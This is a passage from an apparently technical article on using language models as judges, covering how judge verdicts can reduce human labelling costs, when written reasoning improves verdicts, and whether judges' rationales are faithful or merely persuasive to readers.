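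*variance of the estimate = σ² × [ (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N ],*

where σ² is the variance of a single human label. Human labels alone would give σ²/*n*. As *N* grows, the second term disappears, and *n* labels become as good as *n*/(1 − ρ²). No number of additional judge verdicts can raise the gain above 1/(1 − ρ²).

The judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a correlation of 0.61 with human labels when half the answers are good. With unlimited verdicts from this judge, 100 human labels give a standard error of 4 points, compared with 5 points from the labels alone and 6.5 from the Rogan-Gladen correction. Getting the same standard error from labels alone would take 160 of them.

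### How to split a budget

The formula also shows how to divide money between people and the judge. If a human label costs *h* and a judge verdict costs *m*, the total is *nh* + *Nm*. The best split is the one at which another dollar would reduce the variance equally whether it went to people or to the judge, so that (1 − ρ²)/(*n*²*h*) equals ρ²/(*N*²*m*). Rearranged, this gives

*N/n = √( ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × h/m ).*

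Suppose a judge's verdicts have a correlation of 0.7 with human labels, a human label costs $5, a verdict costs one cent, and the budget is $1,000. The ratio of verdicts to human labels then comes to about 22, so the money buys around 192 human labels and 4,200 verdicts. Together these are as precise as 360 human labels, compared with the 200 that the same budget would buy without the judge. The judge therefore makes the budget go only 1.8 times as far, even though a human label costs 500 times as much as a verdict.

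A correlation of 0.7 is also quite high. If human verdicts split evenly between good and bad, and the judge's verdicts do too, the judge has to agree with humans 85% of the time to reach it. GPT-4 agreed with humans at that rate on MT-bench when ties were left out.

| Correlation | Human labels bought | Judge verdicts bought | Worth in human labels | Worth if the judge were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
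| 0.3 | 197 | 1,400 | 214 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 195 | 2,500 | 253 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 192 | 4,200 | 360 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 183 | 8,500 | 882 | 1,053 |
| 0.95 | 176 | 12,000 | 1,589 | 2,051 |

In every row, most of the money still goes to people, who receive $880 of the $1,000 even at a correlation of 0.95. A lower price per verdict would help little, because making a judge with a correlation of 0.7 free raises the total only from 360 to 392. A judge at ten cents a verdict, ten times the original price, would reach about the same total as the free one if its correlation were 0.8. Paying more for a judge can therefore make sense if the extra money improves the correlation.

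### Measured savings

Chaganty and colleagues tested the method before model judges existed. They collected about 10,000 human judgements of machine-written summaries and answers, and combined them with word-overlap metrics and a measure of sentence similarity. This cut the cost of evaluation by only 7 to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased method using the same metric could guarantee a better result.

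The saving was small partly because the metrics tracked quality poorly within a single system. ROUGE-L put the question-answering systems in roughly the right order, but its correlation with human judgements of one system's individual answers was just 0.31. The estimator relies on this answer-level correlation, so a judge that ranks systems well may still replace few labels.

The other reason was disagreement between the human raters. If γ is the variance of the raters' disagreement divided by the variance of real quality between answers, the gain with unlimited metric scores is

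*(1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ),*

where ρ now means the correlation with the average opinion of many raters. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00. Even a metric that matched average opinion perfectly could then only double the value of the labels, because it would have a correlation of just 0.71 with a single rater's verdicts. Clearer human tasks raise this limit. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to correct the summary instead of rating it, and counted the edits, γ fell to 0.36, but the price rose from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary.

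Model judges do modestly better than word overlap. In *AutoEval Done Right*, Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024) applied PPI++ to 16,000 human votes on 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge. They hid most of the votes and tried to recover the chatbots' strengths from the rest. Adding the judge's labels helped as much as having 20 to 25% more human votes, and other judges gave gains of 20 to 35%.

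In two tests outside language, the gain was about 50%. One estimated the accuracy of image classifiers, using each classifier's own confidence in place of a judge. The other assessed models that predict how mutations affect a protein, using laboratory results in place of human labels. There, the version without an adjustable weight did worse than laboratory results alone, so the weight matters in practice.

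These guarantees depend on people labelling a random sample. If an evaluator sends only the strange or difficult answers to people, the average difference on those answers no longer measures the judge's bias on the rest. Boyeau and colleagues give an adjusted method for some of these cases.

### Judges weaker than the systems they grade

Developers most want to evaluate new models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can then save at most half the human labels. The proof assumes that the judge agrees with the true verdicts at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the system answers correctly. Under that condition, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the gain cannot exceed two, however many verdicts the judge gives.

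A good system makes few mistakes, and a judge no more accurate than the system makes at least as many, so the judge's mistakes make the system's hard to identify. Suppose a system gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Each of the three judges in the table judges 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly.

| Judge | Wrong answers it fails | Right answers it fails | Most that each human label can be worth |
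|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 1 label |
| Makes both kinds of mistake equally often | 50 | 50 | 1.25 labels |
| Catches every wrong answer but is too strict | 100 | 100 | 1.8 labels |

The strict judge and the judge that passes everything are tied for the largest bias in absolute terms, but the strict judge is the most useful of the three once human labels have corrected it. The judge in the middle row passes exactly the right share of answers but helps much less. Agreement alone does not distinguish these judges, and Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100% may be no help at all.

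In their experiments, the gain was usually well below two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for which the judge's own answers served as the key, the gain exceeded two only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-bench, it came close to two for some chatbots but never reached it. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the gain somewhat. With this change, the gain exceeded two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the slightly weaker Llama 3 70B, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

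The theorem covers unbiased estimates of pass-or-fail scores from randomly chosen items, and a weaker version covers judges that report their confidence. Its most important assumption is that judging is about as hard as answering. This assumption fails when the judge has a reference answer or special training for the task, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from a factor of two to a factor of eight. The limit also doesn't apply to sampling separately from different groups of items, though in the experiments this rarely gained more than a factor of two at the frontier.

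In pairwise comparisons, the theorem's condition often fails for another reason. A system's score is its win rate, which may be near 50% even for an excellent system if its rivals are also excellent, while the judge's agreement with human labels is higher. But a judge with 85% agreement and no preference for either side still has a correlation of only 0.7 with those labels, which limits the gain to 1.96. This explains how the MT-bench gains could stay below two even where the theorem does not apply.

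Dorner and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to people. If crowd workers are less accurate than the system they grade, their labels can also save at most half the expert labels. A human label is therefore worth no more than a cheaper model verdict if both correlate equally well with what the evaluator wants to measure.

### Testing a judge as a substitute rater

Many researchers check the model once and then let it judge the remaining items, rather than combining human and model verdicts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether this is justified. The test checks whether the model represents a group of human raters about as well as a member of that group does.

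1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher leaves out one person and measures, item by item, how closely that person and the model each match the remaining raters. For categories, this is the share of raters who gave the same label.
3. The researcher counts the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the person does, and the share on which the person matches them at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
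4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is greater than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the cost and effort of human labelling. The researchers suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for making several tests at once. If the model wins against at least half of them, it passes.

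The allowance for the model's lower cost can decide the result. Suppose the model does at least as well as one rater on 78 of 100 items, and the rater does at least as well as the model on 85, so the rater is ahead by 7 points. Before the correction for repeated tests, the model wins against this rater at the usual 5% level with an allowance of 0.2, but not with 0.1. A pass therefore means that the model is not much worse than a person, given the difference in cost. Calderon and colleagues have built the scalability argument into the standard of quality, which is reasonable as long as the reader of a result knows the allowance.

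Six models from 2024 took the test on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them, though sometimes only after the prompt included worked examples. All six could replace crowd workers in assigning stars to restaurant reviews. No model passed on MT-bench, where the expert raters agreed with each other on only 66% of items. Most items there had just two raters, so leaving one out left only one to compare the model with. A judge can fail this test because the human raters disagree too much to provide a standard.

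Results also varied within a dataset, and one overall pass could easily hide the differences. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. On replies offering emotional support to queer teenagers, all the models passed on sensitivity and all failed on four of the other nine aspects.

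With three raters and 100 items, the test takes 300 human labels, or $1,500 at $5 each. After that, the model may label a million items without further human work, which saves far more labels than PPI can. The guarantee is weaker, though, because the test compares the model with individual people and does not limit the bias of the model's average score. When many people share a labelling job, some of their personal biases cancel out, but when one model does all the labelling, the same biases affect every item.

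### Choosing which answers people label

If human labels are the main expense, it helps to choose carefully which texts to label. To estimate how closely a medical judge's scores track doctors' labels, Unell and colleagues first have several other models score all the texts. They then draw 20 random batches and calculate how well the judge's scores correlate with the other models' scores in each. Doctors label the batch whose correlation is closest to that of the whole collection. The other models' scores are used only to choose the batch, and the final estimate uses the doctors' labels.

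Unell and colleagues tried this with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings. On average, the error in the judge's estimated reliability was 18.7% lower than with random batches, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. It had a lower average error than random batches in 84% of settings, but it did better in only 54% of single trials, so a team that uses it once can't count on saving a third of its labels. The benefit was greatest with very few labels. With 50, the method still had the lower average error in 65 to 79% of settings, depending on the measure of reliability, but it did better in only about half of single trials. The method depends on the other models resembling human raters. If they miss the same things as the judge, a batch can be typical by all the models' ratings but unusual by a doctor's.

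*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) presents a method for deciding whether a system meets a set requirement. The method adjusts how much it relies on the judge as human labels arrive, and uses only human labels if the judge proves inaccurate. Under certain conditions, it needs no more human labels on average than either ordinary human evaluation or a method that always gives the judge full weight.

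### When a ranking is enough

Developers often want to know which of two systems is better, and may not care about their exact scores. Chaganty and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop using absolute scores and look for stable ways to rank systems. Ranking is the best response to the limits described so far, because a bias that affects all systems equally doesn't change their order.

The reply works well for systems far apart in quality. If two systems have true pass rates of 65% and 35%, the judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 reports 69% and 51%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many verdicts as it would with perfect labels, which adds little expense when each verdict costs a cent. The order also stays correct under fairly large differences in the judge's errors between the systems. Its specificity on the weaker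 system would have to fall from 0.7 to about 0.42 before the two appeared equal. Dorner and colleagues give the general rule that, with enough data, a ranking is correct if the bias on every system is less than half the smallest gap between any two.

Finding the best few candidates in a large field also does not require exact scores. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting a cheap judge's bias can find a given share of the top candidates for less money than using a frontier model. The frontier judge found all of them for about 42 cents, so it was still worth paying for when missing one mattered. According to the paper, this price comparison would change with longer prompts, hidden reasoning or new prices.

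Rankings of systems with similar ability are much less reliable. When Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of MMLU questions right, supplied the answer key for the ten best models on that exam, their order changed considerably. Dorner and colleagues also prove that a judge can reverse a ranking entirely. This can happen on questions with two possible answers if every system gets right everything the judge does, plus some questions the judge gets wrong. The best system then disagrees with the judge most often, because it correctly answers the most questions that the judge gets wrong, and so it receives the lowest score.

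If the true pass rates are 50% and 47%, the pass rates from the judge with a *J* of 0.6 differ by only 1.8 points. That gap disappears if the judge's specificity is 3.4 points lower on the weaker system. Measuring a difference in specificity that precisely takes about 1,400 wrong answers from each system, and people would have to label around 2,700 answers from each to find them. Without the judge, they could measure the three-point gap to within three points by labelling about 2,100 answers from each.

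## Whether writing reasons improves the verdict

The more closely a judge's verdicts match human labels, the more labels they can replace. Having the judge write reasons is a simple way to try to improve its verdicts, and if it works, the reasons are useful even when nobody reads them. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have tested very different kinds of writing under the name "chain of thought". A method that helps a judge check a calculation may also not help it rate a short story.

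### Why the order matters

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each by passing all the text so far through a fixed number of computing steps. When the model acts as a judge, that text includes the instructions, the answers under review and anything it has already written. Reasons can therefore change the verdict only if the judge writes them first. If it writes "7" and then three sentences of explanation, the explanation cannot have affected the 7.

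Writing reasons before the verdict can help because a model can do only a limited amount of computation when choosing a single token. A judge that must approve or reject a shopping bill with its first token has to do all the arithmetic while choosing that token. If it writes down the subtotals first, it can use them to work out the total. An error in a subtotal carries forward in the same way.

A judge can give a verdict alone, a verdict followed by reasons that explain a choice already made, or reasons followed by a verdict. Reasons that come first usually take a few sentences, but some judges work through the question at length, often for thousands of tokens. Generative reward models, which are judges whose verdicts developers use to train other models, reason at length first. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many chains of reasoning and training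 makes those that end in the right verdict more likely.

Models don't always give their reasons before their judgment, even when the prompt asks for that order. In the question about Benjamin's books from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 put its formal verdict last, but it opened its explanation by calling the $295 answer correct and only then added up the subtotals.

### Ten maths questions

The Benjamin question comes from a test on ten maths questions. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, in 6 when told to solve the problem itself first, and in 3 when given a reference answer. The ordinary prompt already asks for an explanation before the verdict, so the first two figures compare explaining a choice with solving the problem, and don't show whether giving reasons is better than giving none.

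The same study includes a logic puzzle in which oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas. Asked whether bananas therefore cost more than both, two chatbots wrongly said no. GPT-4 judged both answers accurate and preferred one for explaining the supposed contradiction more clearly, although it solved the puzzle correctly when asked it on its own. In its rationale as a judge, GPT-4 assessed how well the answers read but didn't work through the prices.

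Twenty trials give only a very rough estimate of error rates. If the trials were independent, the 95% margins would run from about 48% to 85% for the ordinary prompt and from 15% to 52% for solving first. But the trials were ten questions, each shown in two orders, and all the answers came from two weak chatbots, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. If both orders of a question always gave the same result, the comparison would be 7 in 10 against 3 in 10. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time. The gap between 6 and 3 errors is even weaker evidence, because chance would produce one at least that large about 45% of the time even with 20 independent trials.

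When GPT-4 solved the problem before grading, Zheng and colleagues found many cases in which its own solution repeated exactly the mistake in the answers it was grading. Those answers came earlier in its input, so they could influence its solution. The reference answers avoided this problem because they were written in a separate call.

### Asking for reasons that come too late

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found that asking a model to give reasons after its rating made a difference, even though reasons written after a rating can't affect it. They had a June 2023 version of ChatGPT rate summaries from SummEval and chatbot replies from Topical-Chat. SummEval contains 6,400 items across four qualities, by Calderon and colleagues' count. Chiang and Lee sampled 20 outputs per item, averaged the ratings and correlated the averages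 with human ratings. The table gives the mean correlation over the four qualities in each collection.

| What the prompt asks for | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| A number only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| An answer in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Asking for an explanation after the rating produced 0.15 of the total gain of 0.18 on SummEval, and 0.10 of 0.16 on Topical-Chat. This part of the gain must come from the wording of the prompt, because ChatGPT chose the rating before it wrote the explanation. Another result supports this. When the prompt allowed any form of answer, ChatGPT still mostly replied with just a number, but it did better than when it was told to give only a number.

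Chiang and Lee suggest, but did not test, that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to human ones. They recommend always asking for an explanation, but found that neither explaining first nor rating first was significantly better. Their evidence covers two tasks and one model, now long out of date. But it shows that comparing "explain, then rate" with "give only a number" mixes the effect of asking for an explanation with the effect of writing it before the rating. To isolate the effect of the written reasons, a researcher has to compare prompts that ask for the same things in a different order, or use one prompt and switch the model's reasoning on and off.

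Chiang and Lee also tested another technique called chain of thought. In G-Eval, other researchers' method, the model first turns the rating criteria into a list of evaluation steps, which are then included in the prompt for every item. On SummEval, these steps improved the ratings of three qualities but worsened those of fluency. On Topical-Chat, they made little difference except for one quality, whose ratings got worse. Chiang and Lee point out that the steps often just paraphrase the criteria already in the prompt.

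### How a short explanation can lose information

A written score doesn't show how sure the judge was. Before writing a score, the judge assigns a probability to every possible score. Suppose it gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. If it writes the most likely score, both answers get a 7. The probability-weighted averages, 7.4 and 6.6, show that it rates the first answer higher.

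An explanation can destroy the information in how a judge spreads its probability across scores. Once the judge has written that an answer is clear but thin, its score depends on that one view of the answer, and nearly all the probability may fall on a single score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that GPT-4o's distribution over scores from 1 to 9 had an average standard deviation of 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 points after a brief one.

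They tested four judges on the 2,985 pairs of answers in RewardBench, a common test set for judges, and on 1,132 pairs from MT-bench on which all the human raters agreed. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when they used the averages instead of the most likely scores or choices. A tie counts as half a correct verdict. Prometheus-2-7B is a small model that other researchers trained as a judge.

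| Judge | Scores each answer separately: no explanation | With explanation | Picks the better answer: no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.0% | 87.4% | 90.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 72.7% | 68.6% | 74.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.1% | 63.8% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.8% | 69.7% |

When the judges gave scores, explanations made them less accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons across models, tasks and ways of presenting the answers. The average loss on RewardBench was 6.5 points when each answer had its own prompt. It was 1.4 points when the researchers used the most likely score, so an evaluator who sees only the judge's text loses much less accuracy by asking for an explanation. With the most likely score, explanations slightly helped GPT-4o, the strongest of the four judges.

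The small models had more trouble choosing directly between two answers, and explanations helped them with this task. Wang and colleagues think that comparing two answers is harder for a judge, so the benefit of reasoning for a small model outweighs the information lost from its probabilities. Having the judge score both answers in the same prompt largely removed the need for an explanation. Assigning two scores may itself serve as an intermediate step that uses far fewer tokens than an explanation.

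### Long reasoning

Newer models can reason at much greater length than the brief explanations in that study. The open-weight Qwen3 models are convenient for testing whether this helps, because the same model can run with reasoning switched on or off. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the two modes on RewardBench, using three small Qwen3 models. They used the same prompt in both modes, so the prompt's wording cannot explain the difference, and they showed every pair of responses in both orders. They also tested the models with reasoning off and a rubric, a written list of criteria, added to the prompt. The results below are for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters.

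| RewardBench category | No reasoning | Reasoning | Rubric, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.1% | 96.1% | 93.2% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 78.8% | 68.9% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Reasoning problems, including maths and code | 77.1% | 96.1% | 78.5% |

The largest gain, 19 points, came on reasoning problems, where accuracy rose from 77% to 96%. Extra computation alone doesn't explain this gain. Combining three runs without reasoning used more computation than reasoning did, but raised accuracy only to 77.8%. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt used more than three times as much computation as reasoning and raised accuracy to 79.2%. A reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, raised it to 85.7%. Reasoning therefore helped more than a reference answer, although in the 2023 test a reference answer had appeared to help more than solving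 the problem first.

A judge has to be capable enough to benefit from writing reasons. Turning reasoning on raised the accuracy of the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 52% to 70% on the reasoning problems, but its accuracy on difficult chat and safety stayed below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, using Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on RewardBench and two harder sets, RewardBench 2 (1,865 prompts) and JudgeBench (620 pairs in which one answer is verifiably correct). On all three, reasoning helped most clearly in maths and coding. It did little for safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy. The benefit also shrank as the models grew, because larger models already judged well without reasoning.

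They then trained a small program to decide, pair by pair, whether the judge should reason. On pairs like those the program was trained on, the combined system matched the judge that always reasoned, and often beat it, with about half the computation. It could beat that judge only if reasoning had spoiled some verdicts that the model got right without it. With the 4-billion-parameter model, raising the average computation from two to four times that of a judge that never reasons improved accuracy only from 85.5% to 86.7%, so most of the benefit evidently came from a minority of the pairs.

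*Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that grade responses involving images, also found that reasoning helped small models more than large ones. At around 30 billion parameters, reasoning did not significantly improve verdicts in one model family, InternVL3.5. In the other, Qwen3-VL, it improved verdicts on problems with checkable answers and slightly worsened those on open-ended tasks.

These models learned to reason mainly from problems with checkable answers, such as maths, rather than from judging, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the skill carries over. They also cite several studies from 2025 in which reinforcement learning on judging tasks improved judges further. However, *Multi-Crit* reports that reinforcement learning on data from particular fields did not improve how well models built on Qwen2.5-VL judged reasoning problems, and made them worse at recognising trade-offs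 between criteria.

These comparisons are weak evidence about the strongest judges of 2026, which are far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter model. If the benefit keeps shrinking as models get larger, a strong judge may need long reasoning only for problems it can't solve immediately. Those would still include many of the problems developers now use to test their best systems.

### Answers that can be checked and matters of taste

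Reasoning helps most when a verdict depends on a fact that the judge can work out, such as whether a sum is right or whether code does what the user asked. The judge still has to work it out, though. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, writing a brief explanation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning problems from 81.9% to 70.2% when the model scored each answer separately. A few sentences about an answer's strengths and weaknesses don't check its arithmetic, but they still narrow the spread of the judge's scores.

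Knowledge questions can have definite answers too, but reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Zhang and colleagues looked at individual cases and found that judges usually gave the same verdict with and without reasoning when the task was to recall a fact or answer a short question. Reasoning made some verdicts worse because the judge expanded the task and brought in irrelevant considerations.

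Safety verdicts depend on a policy about matters such as when a response should refuse and how firmly. A rubric can state that policy, but a judge can't derive it by reasoning. This probably explains why the rubric beat reasoning on safety by about 8 points with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and by about 13 points with the next smaller one. The smallest model, however, did worse with the rubric than without it.

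Most tests of judges provide less evidence about taste than they seem to. On ordinary chat in RewardBench, reasoning added only one point, but Qwen3 was already right 95% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement. Ratings on which people disagree are better evidence. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024) had several models rate short stories and found that asking for an explanation had a negligible effect on the ratings. Mikhailov and colleagues, whose five criteria include how natural a response sounds, found that asking for rationales did not consistently raise agreement with human raters.

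Calderon and colleagues tested step-by-step explanations in their study of whether models can replace human raters. They used four models on five datasets of up to 300 items each, repeatedly sampling 100 items and three raters. They measured the share of items on which a model matched the other raters at least as well as a person did. Explanations raised this share by about 2 points on average, although they lowered performance in 45% of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the gain came from SummEval, where GPT-4o rose from 49% to 67%. On the dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, three of the four models got slightly worse.

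Even the SummEval gain may have had little to do with judging quality. Four worked examples without reasoning raised GPT-4o further, to 74%, and improved the other three models by 26 to 34 points. The researchers attribute this to the examples aligning the models' scores more closely with how people used the scale. A model can assess a summary sensibly and still score it 3 where these raters would give it a 4, a mismatch that a few human scores can correct but reasoning about the summary cannot.

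On matters of taste, there may also be no correct answer for the reasoning to find. If half of readers prefer a plain style and half an ornate one, a judge can write a good argument for either, but committing to one side doesn't bring it closer to the readers as a group. Disagreement between raters also makes improvements harder to detect in these tasks.

### Accuracy and faithfulness

When accuracy rises from 77% to 96% with the same prompt, the reasoning text written before the verdict almost certainly helped the model reach many of the correct verdicts. Such a large gain is therefore evidence that a judge's reasoning is not always a justification for a choice it had already made.

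The gain in accuracy from reasoning is much weaker evidence about any particular rationale. Of every 100 reasoning problems, Qwen3 judged about 77 correctly without reasoning and 96 with it, so it must have judged at least 73 correctly both ways. On those 73, the reasoning may have produced the verdict or only accompanied one the model would have given anyway, and the accuracy figures would be the same in either case.

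Where the reasoning did change the verdict, other things could also have influenced it, because the model computes the verdict from all the text it is given, including the order and length of the answers. On difficult chat, reasoning raised the accuracy of Jayarao and colleagues' judge from 60% to 79%. Yet when they swapped the order of the answers in a sample of pairs from RewardBench, about 20% of its verdicts on difficult chat still changed, compared with 27% without reasoning. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the model's output varied from run to run. If order caused the others, a rationale that discusses only the content of the answers is incomplete, even if writing it made the verdict more accurate.

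Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct verdicts doesn't close this gap, because it reinforces any text that leads to the right verdict, including text that omits part of what the model relied on. Faithful reasons can also accompany poor verdicts. A judge that always picked the longer answer, and said so, would be giving faithful reasons, but that rule agreed with people only 42% of the time, counting ties, in the test by Salinas and colleagues.

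## What readers gain from a judge's reasons

A judge's rationale may help its reader even if it does not make the verdict more accurate. Supporters of model judges claim at least four such benefits, only some of which require the rationale to be faithful.

| Use | What the rationale must be | Must it be faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a wrong verdict | Specific enough to check | No |
| Finding the fault in a graded answer | Correct about the fault and its place | No |
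| Improving the judge's prompt or rubric | Right about what drives the verdicts in general | Yes |
| Answering someone who contests a grade | Correct, and complete enough to act on | Yes |

A reader needs a claim to check in order to catch a wrong verdict. Anyone who adds up the subtotals in GPT-4's rationale about Benjamin's books will find the error, but GPT-4's praise of the Federal Reserve reply as "relevant and accurate" gives the reader nothing so specific to check. Mikhailov and colleagues found that most rationales for wrong verdicts support those verdicts, so the reader has to check the rationale against the answer itself.

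A programmer who reads that a function fails on an empty list can use that information if it is true, even if the fault didn't influence the grade. But a developer who wants to change the judge needs to know what did influence the grade. If the judge's explanations mention missing sources but its grades depend on length, rewriting the criterion on sources won't help. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) warns that a judge's explanations can shift to fit labels and other irrelevant cues.

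A student who contests a failed essay should get the judge's actual reasons for failing it. A good argument for failing the essay doesn't answer the complaint if it played no part in the verdict. If the student wants to revise the essay, the rationale also has to cover every problem that would keep it from passing.

### Raters who changed their votes

The best-known evidence that rationales help readers comes from MT-bench. When a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues told the rater so and showed them GPT-4's rationale. The rater could then call the judgment wrong, call it reasonable but keep their vote, or call it reasonable and ask to change their vote. Raters called the judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better.

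Some of these rationales surely helped. In one example, the user asked for headlines about bio-energy that also addressed its ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 wrote in its rationale that one chatbot's headlines never mentioned ethics, which a rater could confirm in seconds.

The percentages can't show how often this happened, because the study did not establish who was right in each disagreement and included no judgments known to be wrong. Suppose there are 100 disagreements, and either GPT-4 or the rater is right in each. If GPT-4 is right in 60, and raters change their vote in 30 of those and in 4 of the other 40, then 30 votes become right and 4 become wrong. If GPT-4 is right in only 40, and raters change their vote in 14 of those and in 20 of the other 60, then 14 votes become right and 20 become wrong. Both cases produce the reported 34%.

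Some raters might also have changed their vote without seeing a rationale, because they took a second look or learned that another judge disagreed. They earned $20 for 20 questions, at about $35 an hour, so they spent an average of less than two minutes on each question and its follow-up. However, the notice did not name GPT-4, which should have limited any deference to its reputation.

People who call a rationale reasonable are judging its plausibility, and they can approve of explanations that are false. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people rated explanations of why a system recommended something. Their favourite type could not have been factually correct about the user's preferences or how the system worked. They also tended to rate longer explanations higher, with a correlation of 0.46.

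*Explainable AI in Usable Privacy and Security* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025) describes a similar gap between users' approval of explanations and the quality of those explanations. It presents a browser tool that uses GPT-4o to rate websites' privacy policies and explain each rating. Twenty-two people tried the tool. Participants found the explanations helpful, but some complained that they were generic and differed little between good and bad ratings, and asked for evidence from the policy. Some also noticed that the tool's chat replies did not match its ratings.

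### How to tell correction from persuasion

An experiment that separates the two needs questions with known answers and a judge that is sometimes wrong.

1. The researcher chooses pairs of answers that a program or a proof can check, and collects the judge's verdicts and rationales. Half of the verdicts are right and half are wrong.
2. Raters vote on each pair without help.
3. The researcher randomly assigns them to three groups. One group only looks again, another also sees the judge's verdict, and the last sees the verdict with its rationale.
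4. Raters vote again, and the researcher counts the changes separately for right and wrong verdicts.

Comparing the last two groups isolates the effect of the rationales. Rationales make raters more accurate to the extent that they win more votes for right verdicts than for wrong ones. On questions of taste, where nobody knows the right verdict, the researcher can have the judge argue for each side. GPT-4 argued for each side unprompted when it compared the two answers on Japanese business etiquette in both orders. If the two rationales persuade about the same number of raters, the raters are responding to the presence of an argument rather than its content.

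The separate counts matter because overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose raters accept 70% of a judge's right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, and that with rationales they accept 85% and 50%. If the judge is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises from 70% to 78%. Yet they are no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and accepting everything would have given them 80%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, measures this ability as

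*d′ = z(share of right verdicts accepted) − z(share of wrong verdicts accepted),*

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. In the example, *d′* goes from 1.05 to 1.04. Only the raters' willingness to accept verdicts has changed.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) applies this distinction to models that judge answers about images. When the image, question and answer stayed the same, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the models' judgments about as much, on average, as deliberate persuasion did. Because the readers in that study were models, it shows only that explanations can have this effect without any intent to persuade.

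### People with right and wrong models

Studies of people come closer to the experiment, though most test explanations of a model's answers rather than rationales for grades. An early one, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), gave people claims to check, with or without explanations from a model and passages from a search. People relied too much on explanations that were wrong. To reduce this, the study also tried contrastive explanations, which argue both for and against a claim.

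*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports human accuracy separately for right and wrong model answers on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. An evaluator would have the most reason to pass such questions to people. The model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of help based on its output raised human accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, but by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, a gain that could be due to chance. When people saw the model's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

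The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model alone answered 60% of them correctly.

| What people saw | Agreed with the model when it was right | Recovered from its error when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
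| Its predicted probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's explanation | more than 68.3% | more than 36.2% | 72.5% |

Persuasion alone can't account for the last row, because the model's explanations also helped people most when the model was wrong. People who saw them were the only group that did better than the model. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. Someone checking a claim about the world often has nothing to compare the explanation with.

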